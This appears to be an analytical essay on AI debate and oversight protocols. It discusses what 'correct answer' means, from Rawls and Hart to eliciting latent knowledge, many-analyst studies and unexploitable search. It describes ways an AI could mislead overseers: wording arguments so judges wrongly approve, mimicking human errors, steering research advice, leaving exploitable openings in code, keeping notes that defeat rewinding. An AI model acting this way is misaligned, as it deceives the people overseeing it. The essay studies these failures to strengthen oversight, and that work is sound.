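1. The prover runs M, lists all the questions and answers, and sends V a hash of the list, a short fingerprint that prevents the prover from altering the list later.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that M outputs yes if it receives the answers on the list.
3. V picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and V puts those questions to O.

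If M's true output is no, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, since M would otherwise still have output no. The chance that 2/ε random checks miss all of them is at most 1/e², or about 14%, and repeating the protocol lowers it. For ε = 1%, V makes 200 queries whether M makes ten thousand or ten million. Debate requires only one query, but it also requires an honest opponent. A prover with unlimited computing power could also break the cryptography.

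Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment. People make mistakes, so an output that would change if a handful of answers changed does not mean much. They suggest developers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This is plausible for an overall assessment that draws on many opinions. It works less well for the contract. Suppose M asks five lawyers about each of the 400 clauses, takes the majority on each clause, and outputs yes only if every clause passes. If all 2,000 answers are yes, changing three answers about clause 4 is enough to change the output, so M can tolerate only two changes and ε is 0.1%. The protocol then calls for 2,000 spot checks, the same as the number of questions M asks. Hiring more lawyers hardly helps, because ε stays below 1/800 however many there are, which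 keeps 2/ε above 1,600. One lawyer could have read the whole contract by answering 400 questions. Asking several people guards against one person's mistake, but the output still depends on every clause. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

Guan and colleagues still assume robustness but replace the cryptography with rewinding. V saves the AI model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model cannot adjust its answers to match one another because it does not remember the other questions, much as with the separate copies in cross-examination. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that V does not reset. V again asks O roughly 1/ε questions, and the protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

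They tested the protocol with the same kind of six-pixel digit classifier that judged the 2018 debate experiment. The program showed the classifier many random selections of six pixels from the same image and output yes if most of the resulting votes were for a given digit. For programs that made up to 67 million queries, V needed a median of about 76 queries, and its chance of accepting a wrong output was about one in a trillion. For the largest programs, the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run. V verifies only the output that follows from the classifier's votes, so if the classifier mistakes most six-pixel views of a 7 for a 1, the protocol will confirm with near certainty that the program's output for "1" is yes.

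Chen and colleagues also consider an assumption about O instead of M, namely that O's answers follow a polynomial of fairly low degree over a finite field. V then needs only one query. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes M's questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. V picks a random field element u and checks that F(u) = O(G(u)). Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a tiny share of a large field's elements, so this check almost certainly exposes a false F. But the protocol requires O to answer G(u), which is usually not a question that anybody could put into words. A database can meet this requirement, since a standard method extends its entries to a polynomial, but a lawyer would again be asked about something like a contract with x = 37 and y = 82.

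*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives a third way to do without an opponent. The oracle cryptographically signs each answer, so the prover cannot invent answers. This allows efficient checking of every program, robust or not. However, it saves no human time when the oracle is a person, because the prover needs a signed answer to every query M makes and cannot sign its own predictions. The signature also proves only that the person gave the answer, which could still be wrong, as a doctor's approval of bloodletting would have been in 1850.

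Robustness doesn't protect against the 1850 panel's mistakes either, because it is defined relative to O's answers, whether or not they are true. If we knew from some other source that the panel was wrong on at most a fraction ε of M's questions, a program that is robust with a perfectly accurate judge would give the same output with the panel as with that judge. But the doctors' mistakes about bloodletting have a common cause, so M could rephrase the question a thousand times, or ask a thousand doctors of the period, and get the same wrong answer nearly every time.

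All of these protocols also take M as given. Guan and colleagues have V read the whole program once in advance and reuse what it stored for each new input. Chen and colleagues note that their verifier has a description of the computation but lacks the computing power to carry it out. They leave open whether anything similar is possible when the verifier has no such description. Developers are in that position when they train an AI system on a task they do not know how to do themselves.

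## Three meanings of calling the program's output the correct answer

A debate can establish M^O(x) even if nobody has shown that M^O(x) is true. How much this matters depends on what people mean when they call the output the correct answer. Suppose a client asks "Is this contract any good?" and M outputs yes. "Yes is the correct answer" could then mean any of the following:

- On the constitutive reading, yes is correct because M outputs yes when O answers its questions. There is no further fact that the output has to match.
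- On the evidential reading, a fact that doesn't depend on M or O settles the client's question. The output is evidence of that fact, and it may be wrong.
- On the safety reading, the client can safely act on the output. It need not be true, as long as acting on it does no unacceptable harm.

We can tell the readings apart by changing the judge. Suppose a stricter lawyer takes over as O, and M's output on the same contract changes from yes to no. On the constitutive reading, the correct answer has changed as well. On the evidential reading, the contract is still as good or bad as it was, so one of the two outputs is wrong. On the safety reading, both outputs may be acceptable. If the contract is good, rejecting it loses the client a deal but doesn't expose the client to danger.

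On the evidential reading, we can also ask how strong the evidence is. Suppose M outputs yes on 95% of good contracts and on 10% of bad ones. If half of all drafts are good, a contract that gets a yes has about a 90% chance of being good. If only one draft in ten is good, that chance falls to 51%. None of these figures come from the debate theorems. On the constitutive reading, the figures make no sense, because a contract that gets a yes is good by definition.

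The safety reading needs a second requirement because, where doing nothing is safe, a program that outputs "no" to every proposal is safe to follow but useless.

### What the debate researchers wrote

Brown-Cohen and colleagues remark that human judgment defines correctness for laws and contracts, which suggests the constitutive reading. Their formal definition of what it means for M to decide a language L fits that reading if L is defined as the set of contracts that M accepts when it consults O. The definition also allows L to be the set of contracts that really are good, but "M decides L" is then a strong assumption, because it means that M's output is correct for every contract. The proofs are the same in both cases.

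Other passages fit the evidential reading better. In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that "human judgement is fallible in many ways" and ask what would happen if O answered some queries incorrectly. A judge can be fallible only if something other than the judge's own answers makes an answer right. But the passage also fits a constitutive reading in which careful human judgment sets the standard and everyday judgment falls short of it. A tired rater, for example, may give an answer that she would reject after a night's sleep. A model that has learned to imitate raters from a limited sample may also fail to match them.

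This is harder to defend when O stands for other kinds of information, such as search results or camera readings. A camera image of crates in a warehouse is evidence that the goods have arrived, but it doesn't make that true.

The safety reading is clearest in the work of UK AISI. In a post on systematic human error, written after its safety case for debate, the institute states one of debate's underlying assumptions as the claim that M is safe when it consults the human oracle. This claim is not directly about truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise a related concern when they discuss AI systems that propose a plan and argue that it will have the desired effect. They consider such problems arguably the most important for safety. But M's output can only be evidence about whether a plan will work, because that depends on what happens in the future.

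The 2023 paper's remarks about contracts and fallible raters explain why the problem is worth studying. The paper doesn't offer a theory of truth, and these remarks don't have to form a single philosophical position.

### Four questions

The easiest case is whether a number is prime. Suppose M asks people whether 91 is prime. Many would say yes, since 91 doesn't appear in the usual multiplication tables, but 91 is 7 × 13. M would then output yes, and the constitutive reading would give the wrong result. A better program would divide 91 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and never consult O, so its output would be the same for every judge. A short proof shows that trying every prime up to a number's square root always works, so the output is conclusive evidence. The safety reading is also useful if the user needs a prime for an encryption key. A mistaken yes may let an attacker read the messages, but after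 a mistaken no the user only has to spend a moment trying another number.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. M is a plan for reviewing the published studies, and some of its steps consult O on whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. They reasonably call this a question of judgment, but whether students learn more with caffeine doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the studies. Suppose researchers ran twenty trials and never published the twelve that found no effect. O could assess the other eight correctly, and M might still output yes when caffeine does nothing, because M doesn't check for unpublished trials. On the evidential reading, then, M must seek the right evidence as well as consult a reliable judge.

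The constitutive reading is much more plausible for the meaning of a contract clause. In the earlier example, "The supplier shall notify the buyer's agent once he has inspected the goods," no measurement could reveal whether "he" is the supplier or the agent. The answer depends on how people use such sentences and, if the parties go to court, on what the court decides. But O in this example is the client's lawyer, not the court. If she says "he" is the agent and a court later rules that he is the supplier, most people would say she was wrong. Her answer was a prediction of another human judgment, so the evidential reading applies even here.

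An agent's plan can be "acceptable" in two senses. Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's computers proposes to delete two terabytes of old backups to free up space. "Acceptable" may mean that the owner permits the deletion, in which case her saying yes makes it acceptable. It may also mean that the deletion will do no damage. If the backups hold the only copy of the payroll records, deleting them does damage even if she says yes. This second, safety reading suits the case because approving a harmful plan loses the records, while rejecting a harmless one only wastes some disk space. M could therefore output no unless O confirms that a second copy exists, even though this would block many harmless deletions.

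### Rawls on procedures and their results

Philosophers have faced a similar problem with justice, where people sometimes judge whether a result is just by how it came about. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, sorts procedures by whether there is an independent standard for the right result and whether the procedure is sure to meet it.

His example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake. The standard is equal shares, and the rule that whoever cuts the cake takes the last piece achieves it. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The standard is that the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of legal rules guarantees this. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whatever it is.

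Doubly-efficient debate involves two procedures, the debate and the program M. The debate has an independent standard, M's output, and is certain to meet it if the judge is consistent and one debater is honest, as in the cake example. When M reviews the caffeine studies, it is more like a criminal trial, because there is a fact to find and M may miss it. A debate can therefore be a perfect procedure for finding M's output even when M is an imperfect procedure for finding the fact. M is like a series of fair bets only on the constitutive reading.

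The comparison with betting has an important flaw, because debate is meant to avoid carrying out M with human answers, while Rawls insists that a pure procedure "must actually be carried out". A distribution isn't fair just because fair bets could have produced it, since they could have produced almost any distribution.

A defender of the constitutive reading could reply that M, unlike a series of bets, has only one possible output if O is consistent. The debate then establishes what M would have output, not just what it could have output. This deals with Rawls's worry that almost anything would count as fair. But it doesn't help when people's actual participation matters. If a polling company could predict every vote in an election perfectly, few people would accept that its forecast had elected anyone. Similarly, correctly predicting that the owner would let the agent delete the backups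 is not the same as having her permission. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' account of deployment, no human answers any questions, so an agent that relied on the debate alone would only ever have a prediction that its owner would give permission.

A second difference is that Rawls can explain why the result of the betting is fair, because the bets favour nobody, the players join voluntarily, and nobody cheats. The debate theorems place no comparable conditions on M and O. Anyone who claims that M's output is correct by definition therefore has to explain separately why this particular M and O are fit to define correctness.

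### Hart on final decisions

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examined the claim that the law is whatever the courts say it is. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, he compares a court to the official scorer of a game. Before there is a scorer, the players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. Once they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, the score is in one sense whatever the scorer says it is. If he records a run in cricket when the batsman never moved, the run counts. But he has still made a mistake, because the scoring rule hasn't changed and his job is to apply it.

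Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. This scorer can't make a mistake, since there is nothing for him to get right or wrong. O is in the same position on the constitutive reading, but is like the scorer in cricket on the evidential reading. The theorems require only that O's answers are final, meaning that neither debater can appeal against them, which does not imply that the answers are infallible.

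In Hart's comparison, a cricketer who states the score is trying to apply the scoring rule, not to predict what the scorer will say. In scorer's discretion, Hart argues, such a statement could only be a prediction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debaters are trained to predict what a human would answer, so they are playing scorer's discretion, even if the lawyer is doing her best to apply the law, like a conscientious scorer. A cricketer who says that the scorer has made a mistake may be right, and his team loses no runs for it, but a debater whose case depends on the lawyer being mistaken loses, and training discourages it from making such a case again.

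The comparison has limits. Hart points out that a game can survive some bad rulings, but if the scorer keeps ignoring the rule and the players accept it, they are no longer playing cricket. His example assumes a group of people who know the rule and could object. Nobody in the debate protocol can object to O's answers, so any check has to come from outside, for example from a second group of lawyers who review a sample of those answers. Court rulings also often bind later courts, but if O says that clause 4 is clear, the protocol does not require O to say the same about a slightly different clause in the next contract.

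### Answers from an idealised human process

Before doubly-efficient debate existed, AI researchers had defined answers through a human process that nobody carries out. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. For Hugh, using it is therefore like consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies in turn. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name contains itself, as the process does.

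If someone asks Hugh about the 400-clause contract, he can give half of it to one copy of himself and half to another. Each copy splits its half again, and after nine rounds nobody has more than one clause to read. Hugh and the 798 copies complete the whole job, though each of them only reads one clause or combines two reports.

Christiano described HCH as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but added that it had plenty of problems. HCH thus defines what counts as Hugh's considered view, which may or may not be true. HCH is also a target for a training method in which an overseer uses AI assistants to train better ones. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* explains that repeating the step in which the overseer works with assistants defines what the overseer would want.

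HCH and M^O(x) both replace a vague phrase such as "what a careful person would conclude" with an exact definition. The main difference is that in HCH, Hugh chooses the sub-questions as he goes along, while M contains rules for choosing them that are fixed before the run begins.

HCH may also fail to pick out a single answer. A commenter on Christiano's post, cousin_it, noted that it is defined as a fixed point, meaning a set of answers that stays the same when Hugh uses the machine to work them out again. There may be many such sets. For example, if Hugh passes a question straight to the machine and repeats its answer, then yes and no are both consistent answers. The commenter's more alarming example is an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. M^O(x) has only one possible output, because O's answers are fixed in advance and M stops after T steps. But O could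 still be a person whom a cleverly worded question would mislead.

### What the model knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) starts from a case in which human judgment gives the wrong answer. An AI system controls a vault that holds a diamond. It predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the series with the best-looking result. Some actions would let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. The camera would still seem to show the diamond, so a person watching would say the diamond was safe. Yet the AI system must in some sense have known about the fake, since it used the swap to predict the picture.

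The researchers want to train a part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They worry that training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts the system's knowledge into human terms and answers no. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and answers yes. People supply the training answers for cases they understand, and the two reporters agree on those cases. Where people make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

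"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" defines the correct answer differently, as what the model knows. Suppose the diamond is gone but the video still shows it, and M shows O the video and asks whether the diamond is still there. Then M^O(x) is yes, and the honest debater has to give the same answer as the human simulator. On the constitutive reading, that answer would be correct even though the diamond is gone.

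A better program could ask about the actions as well as the video, or let AI assistants explain them. Christiano and colleagues think this program could still fail, even assuming that methods such as debate train honest assistants that help people learn about the world. Training a neural network may produce some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than scientific research would, even if AI assistants did the research. The system might use an undiscovered fact about transistors in a plan that looks innocent to the best-informed people available. The program's output would then be wrong even though the people had reasoned well from everything they knew.

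The model can also be wrong. If it learned about caffeine from the eight published trials, it may be mistaken, and a direct translator would report its mistake. The definition is also meant only for questions that have a clear answer for anyone who understands what happened. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a reporter to settle borderline cases, such as whether a strawberry that an AI system assembled atom by atom is really a strawberry.

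*Eliciting latent knowledge* treats questions of value differently. An appendix suggests that a person could use the reporter to choose which possible future version of herself to trust, judging only by the next day or so, for example by whether she gets enough to eat. The chosen version then picks a successor, who picks another, and after many steps the AI system acts on its prediction of what the last one would want. The paper admits that it isn't clear whether this process leads anywhere good. Like HCH, the process relies on an idealised series of human judgments. So the paper opposes the constitutive reading on whether the diamond is in the vault, but comes close to it on what people should ultimately want.

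### Can the judge be wrong?

The most troubling consequence of the constitutive reading, as the vault shows, is that some human mistakes become impossible, because O's answers define correctness. Doctors who approved of bloodletting in 1850 and doctors who reject it today would all be right by the standards of their time, so we couldn't say that medicine had learned anything in between. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own question about what happens when O gives incorrect answers would make no sense either.

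One response is to idealise the judge. O could stand for what a person would say with more time, better information and good colleagues, so that actual people's answers can be wrong. But V consults actual people, whose answers would then be only evidence of what the ideal judge would say. The ideal judge of the vault will also still be wrong if she has only the video. If her better information includes the fact that the diamond is gone, then her answer is correct because of where the diamond is, and her judgment adds nothing to the definition.

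The best defence of the constitutive reading is that some questions have no further standard. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars, but nobody thought of a child's electric toy car when they made the rule. Until someone weighs the children's fun against the quiet of the park, the rule doesn't settle whether the toy car is banned. Hart says of some deeper doubts about the powers of the British Parliament that "there is no answer—only answers". If an official allows the toy car, a critic may disagree, but can't point to a fact that the official got wrong. Whether a clause is "reasonably clear" is often a question of this kind.

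I would not take this to mean that any decision is as good as any other, and Hart doesn't either.

A question can have bad answers even if no single answer is correct. An official who bans the toy car because its owner refused to pay a bribe has decided badly, even if a ban would have been reasonable. So even for questions like this one, O's answer settles the matter only if it falls within the range of reasonable answers.

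Questions that have no answer are also easy to confuse with questions whose answer nobody can check. A commenter on UK AISI's post about systematic error objected that nobody can measure how often human judges are wrong, because many questions have no source of true answers to compare theirs with. The reply was that in some cases a team of experts with more time can produce more accurate answers for comparison. This gives developers something to measure against, but it doesn't show that the experts' answers are correct by definition. For example, the number of trees in the Amazon on the first day of 1500 was either odd or even, though nobody will ever find out which, and a panel's verdict that it was odd wouldn't make it odd.

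A program often mixes these kinds of question. M might ask the lawyer whether each clause is reasonably clear, whether the supplier has insurance, and whether the client could survive a year's delay. Her yes about clarity may nearly settle that question. Her yes about the insurance is false if the policy lapsed last week, and her yes about the delay is a forecast. If M outputs yes only when all the answers are yes, the client can rely on the result no more than on the least reliable answer.

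## Who writes the program

If nobody wrote the right questions, a client can end up with a bad contract even though the lawyer answered every question correctly. Suppose clause 2 of a five-clause contract requires the supplier to deliver the goods to the buyer's warehouse, while clause 5 requires the buyer to collect them from the supplier's depot. Each clause is clear on its own, but the parties can't carry out both.

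The program from the earlier debates asks O "Is this clear?" about each clause and outputs yes if all five answers are yes. A second program asks the same five questions, then asks "Do these two conflict?" about each of the ten pairs of clauses. It outputs yes only if every clause is clear and no pair conflicts. The same lawyer answers for both programs:

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
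| Questions about single clauses | 5, all answered "clear" | 5, all answered "clear" |
| Questions about pairs | none | 10, one answered "they conflict" |
| Entries in the true record | 6 | 16 |
| Output | yes | no |
| Questions a human answers in the debate | at most 1 | at most 1 |

In a debate about the first program, B loses even if it knows about the conflict, because none of the six entries is about the conflict. In a debate about the second program, A can claim yes only by writing a false entry. If A records that clauses 2 and 5 are compatible, B points to that entry, V shows the two clauses to the lawyer, and A loses. Debate therefore enforces each program's output equally reliably, even though the first program outputs yes and the second outputs no.

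The supplier might prefer the first program and the buyer the second. Without debate, the first would also take much less human time. For a contract with 400 clauses, it asks 400 questions and the second asks 80,200, which would take a lawyer more than 6,600 hours at five minutes each. With debate, human time is no reason to leave out the pairs, which is an advantage for anyone who wants a thorough check. But the debaters have more work, because they have to predict all 80,200 answers without a mistake.

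Three clauses can conflict even when no two of them do, and 400 clauses form about 10.6 million groups of three. Checking groups of every size would take about 2⁴⁰⁰ questions, more than any debater could work through, so whoever writes M has to decide which groups to leave out.

M could instead show O the whole contract and ask "Is this any good?" That program has one line and leaves nothing out, but the lawyer is back to reading 400 clauses. Whoever writes M decides how to divide the work between the program and the judge.

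### A plan from the person asking

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' caffeine example, the researcher who has the question also writes the program. Her plan has four steps:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Keep only the studies that (a) have no clear methodological flaws and (b) are randomised controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks.
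3. Combine the results with a random effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to differ from one study to the next.
4. Use meta-regression to find out which features of the studies go with larger or smaller effects.

As A carries out the plan, it lists everything relevant, such as the passages that explain why it kept a study. B examines each step and may object. Step 2(a) goes to O, but the researcher settled most of the rest when she wrote the plan, including the use of exams as the measure and the six-week minimum.

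These choices can decide the result. Suppose O finds no clear flaw in ten trials of equal size. In the five that lasted between six and eleven weeks, caffeine raised exam scores by an average of four points. The other five lasted twelve weeks or longer and showed no gain. The average gain is two points under the six-week rule but would be zero under a twelve-week rule, even with the same answers from O. B has nothing to object to even if it believes six weeks is too short, because A followed the instruction.

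The theorems also require a program that outputs one bit, yes or no, but the plan's four steps produce an estimate and an account of how the studies differ. Somebody has to add a rule such as "output yes if the average gain is above zero" or "output yes if it is at least three points". A gain of two points gives yes under the first rule and no under the second.

There is a good case for leaving such choices to the person asking. If the researcher is advising a university on whether to put coffee machines in its library, she knows how large a gain would justify the cost, which an expert on caffeine can't tell her. But she also needs to know that short trials may mislead and that journals publish some results more readily than others. People who most need an AI system's help with a question are often least able to write a good program for answering it.

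### A plan from the AI

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also consider the case where the AI system proposes the plan, which they call a witness, w. Formally, a problem L belongs to the class NP^O if there is a polynomial-time program M such that x is in L exactly when some w, of length polynomial in n, makes M^O(x, w) = 1. The protocol is the same as in the debates described earlier, except that A first writes down w, and A and B then debate what M outputs on x and w.

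Theorem 7.1 gives an (O(T), O(l log T), O(1))-debate protocol with cross-examination that deterministically decides L, given a witness, if L is in NP^O and M runs for T steps with questions of length l. Theorem 5.3 gives the debaters' bound for the same protocol as O(T log T), so the missing log T factor in Theorem 7.1 is probably a slip. Theorem 7.2 covers human answers that vary. Its bounds are (O(K²T log T), O(K² + l log T), O(K²)), where K limits how much M's output can change when the probabilities of O's answers change slightly. In this case, the debater with the correct claim wins with probability at least 3/5.

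The theorems assume that a witness w is given, so they count the work of checking w but not the work of finding it, which can be far greater. Trying one combination on a six-digit lock takes a few seconds, while finding the right one may take a million attempts. If A claims that the lock has a working combination but can't produce it, A loses even though the claim is true. Theorem 7.1 doesn't help an AI system that can't find a good plan.

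In the caffeine example with a witness, the researcher no longer supplies the four steps. She asks whether caffeine improves learning and tells A to produce a plan, justify each step, and carry the plan out. The witness is the plan together with its justification. M shrinks to two instructions:

1. Go through the plan and its justification and check that every step is "clearly correct".
2. Execute the plan.

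Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe these instructions as implicit in the researcher's prompt. This solves the problem that the researcher knows too little about trials to write a plan, because she only has to recognise a good one, and human judges answer the hard questions.

But A now influences the questions O has to judge. The researcher chose those questions when she wrote the plan. With a witness, A decides how many steps the argument has and how to word each one, and M passes A's wording on to O. A could justify the six-week rule in one sentence or in thirty, and it could put the weakest part of its case in a separate step or combine it with a stronger part. An honest A can use this freedom to make its argument easy to follow, but a dishonest one can look for the wording most likely to make O wrongly answer yes.

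### What the designer settles

The protocol's designer must make the two implicit instructions explicit before a real system can use them, because the researcher's prompt doesn't. The instruction to V must define a step and specify how much of the justification to show a human. The instruction to the human must specify whether "clearly correct" means beyond reasonable doubt or just more likely than not. A human applying a strict standard might reject every plan for reviewing the caffeine studies, while one applying a lenient standard might accept a plan that ignores unpublished trials. The designer also decides when to consult a human, how to train the judges, and whether to allow counterarguments.

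In newer protocols, the designer also chooses the aggregator, the fixed rule that combines answers to sub-questions into an answer to the question they came from. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that does social science research and defends a claim by citing published papers. Each sub-question is whether a particular paper is correct and supports the claim, and the aggregator is a majority vote.

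Suppose 66 of 99 papers are correct and support the claim. Majority vote gives yes. AND, another aggregator in the paper, gives yes only if every answer is yes, so it gives no. The judge would answer each question about a paper the same way under both rules, so the designer's choice of rule decides the result.

The choice of what to count matters just as much. In the earlier example of twenty caffeine trials, most of the eight published trials support caffeine, but most of the full twenty do not. Li and colleagues require that correct answers to the sub-questions always lead the aggregator to the correct answer, and that a human can easily verify this. This requirement would rule out counting only published trials if caffeine does nothing. But the proof assumes that the aggregator meets the requirement, so somebody has to make sure that it does.

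Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, divide the work differently. Alice breaks a claim into smaller claims, Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, and Alice picks the one where she thinks his estimate is wrong. The rule for combining the smaller claims is again part of the set-up. The table compares these arrangements with the original 2018 proposal, in which a human listens to both debaters.

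| Protocol | Who fixes the program | Who proposes the plan | Who answers the questions | Who picks the disputed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate proposal, 2018 | The designer, as an instruction to the judge | Each debater, for its own answer | The judge weighs the whole exchange | Both debaters, through their replies |
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed program | The person asking or the designer | The same person, because the program is the plan | A predicts every answer, and O answers at most one question if its answers never vary | B |
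| Doubly-efficient debate with a witness | The designer, guided by the user's prompt | A | The same as with a fixed program | B |
| Prover-estimator debate | The designer, who sets the rule for combining smaller claims | Alice | Bob gives probabilities, and O judges the last claim | Alice |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | The designer, who sets an aggregator that all parties accept at the start | Alice | Alice answers the sub-questions, and O answers the last one | Bob, by a weighted random draw |

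In every row, a person fixes some part of the program before the debate begins. The AI systems do more of the planning in the witness protocol and the two recursive ones, but neither debater can change the rule for deciding whether a plan is good enough.

### When opposite answers both pass

With a fixed program, "yes" is correct if M outputs yes, but adding a witness makes "yes" correct if some plan exists that M would pass. The plan doesn't have to be the best one or a typical one. The definition of NP^O therefore has an awkward consequence, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not draw.

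In the example of the ten caffeine trials, M could execute A's plan and output yes if the result supports A's claim. In one debate, A claims that caffeine improves learning. Its plan includes every trial of at least six weeks, on the grounds that six weeks covers a substantial part of a course. The average gain in those trials is two points. In a second debate, A claims that caffeine does not improve learning. Its plan includes only trials of at least twelve weeks, on the grounds that regular coffee drinkers build up a tolerance and short trials overstate the lasting benefit. The average gain in those trials is zero.

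A careful human who read either justification alone might find every step clearly correct. If so, both plans pass and A wins both debates. At most one of A's claims is true, but A counts as the honest debater both times because each claim has a passing plan. The answer the researcher gets therefore depends on which way round she put the question.

B may know about the other plan in each debate, but it can't make much use of it. The protocol lets B name a step where M's check went wrong. If O accepts that six weeks is long enough, the check was right, and B loses by objecting to it. B is not allowed to propose the twelve-week plan and ask O which of the two is better. It could do this in the 2018 proposal, because each debater there defends its own answer, as Bob does when he proposes Bali against Alice's Alaska.

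One repair would be to change M so that A wins only if no rival plan is judged better. B would submit a second plan, and M would compare the two. The debate protocols could handle such a program, but B would have to find a good rival plan, and O would have to judge which of two reasonable plans is better. People may find that much harder than judging whether a single step is clearly correct, and for some pairs of plans there may be no answer.

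The prover-estimator protocol avoids this difficulty by assumption. Its main theorem covers problems in which each answer, yes or no, has a checkable proof exactly when that answer is correct, so opposite answers can never both have a passing proof. The caffeine question, as set out above, is not such a problem, and the protocol has no step that would reveal this to the researcher.

### How much reasonable analysts differ

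The caffeine trials are invented, so they don't show how often reasonable plans lead to different conclusions in practice. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* by giving 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, the same data and asking them whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin.

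The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means that the odds of a red card are the same for both groups and 2 means that they are twice as high for dark-skinned players. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect against dark-skinned players, and nine found no significant relationship. The results differed partly because the teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors.

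If M outputs yes whenever a sound analysis finds a significant effect, twenty of these plans give yes and nine give no. The disagreement is weaker than a contradiction, because a team that finds no significant effect hasn't shown that referees treat everyone alike. Many readers nonetheless drew sweeping conclusions about social science, which Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) addressed in a reanalysis, *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* The point about M requires only two analyses that a competent judge would pass and that lead M to different outputs, whatever one concludes about social science.

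The teams may have been measuring different things. When Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise with AI analysts in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, they told every analyst exactly which quantity to estimate. For the red cards, this was the difference in risk between the two groups after adjustment. They used four language models from 2025 and three datasets, including the one on referees. The analysts still chose how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use.

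A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected those that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or used invalid methods. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. On all three datasets, the conclusions of the runs that passed still differed on whether the data supported the hypothesis. On a question about television news and political views, they also differed on the direction of the effect.

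Bertran and colleagues also varied the analysts' instructions, telling some that the hypothesis was implausible and others to look for analyses that supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the strongest instruction to find support than under the most sceptical one. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs under the former and about a fifth under the latter, but the instructions still shifted the conclusions among the runs that it passed.

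This is close to the situation in a debate with a witness, where an AI system trying to win chooses the plan and a judge checks each step. The comparison isn't exact, because the auditor was a language model, not a person, and had no opponent pointing out the worst step. A debate might well reject some of the runs that passed, but it could not reject a run merely because another sound analysis gave a different result.

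Criticism from other AI systems did little to narrow the range of estimates in a second experiment. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large American investment fund. For the hypothesis about trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Almost all of that spread came from whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the range was at most a quarter of a percentage point.

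Written reviews by other AI systems barely changed the disagreement among the agents. It shrank sharply only after the agents had seen the five top-rated reports, which Gao and Xiao attribute largely to imitation. Such agreement is weak evidence that a program finds the correct answer, because the agents may all have copied a poor choice. The agents also explored fewer methods than human teams do, so they can agree while overlooking reasonable alternatives.

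Whoever writes M could try to end the disagreement by making all these choices in advance. The choice between dollars and shares is easy to specify once somebody has noticed it, but noticing such choices is difficult. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on mapping them, points out that Bertran and colleagues sorted their analysts' decisions with a fixed list of categories, and that about a third of the 1,120 recovered items did not fit it. In one example, a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion.

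### Choosing at random among plans that pass

If M passes many plans, A can choose among them for reasons of its own. UK AISI's proposed response to this danger is *Unexploitable search* (Hilton, Pfau and Irving, 2025), which gives the example of an AI system that advises researchers on which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice may be sound, even though the system consistently avoids mentioning what the researchers have overlooked. A coding system could similarly write programs that all work but leave openings for a later attack. No single answer scores badly, so checking each answer alone gives no reason to penalize the system.

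Hilton and colleagues want the system to have no say in which good solution it picks. They propose a game between two AI systems:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some possible outputs "evil". The label can be arbitrary, and Bob need not know which outputs are really harmful.
2. Alice, who doesn't know the test, produces an output.
3. If the test doesn't label her output evil, Alice wins.
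4. If it does, Bob wins provided that he can produce another output that scores about as well and isn't labelled evil.

Suppose 29 plans pass with equal scores. If Alice always picks the same one, Bob learns to label it evil, offers one of the other 28, and wins every time. If she picks evenly at random, Bob's best test labels 28 plans evil and leaves one for him to offer, so Alice still wins once in 29 games. If she favours some plans, Bob can leave one of the others unlabelled, and she wins less often. If computing power is unlimited, Alice therefore does best by choosing evenly at random among all the best-scoring outputs.

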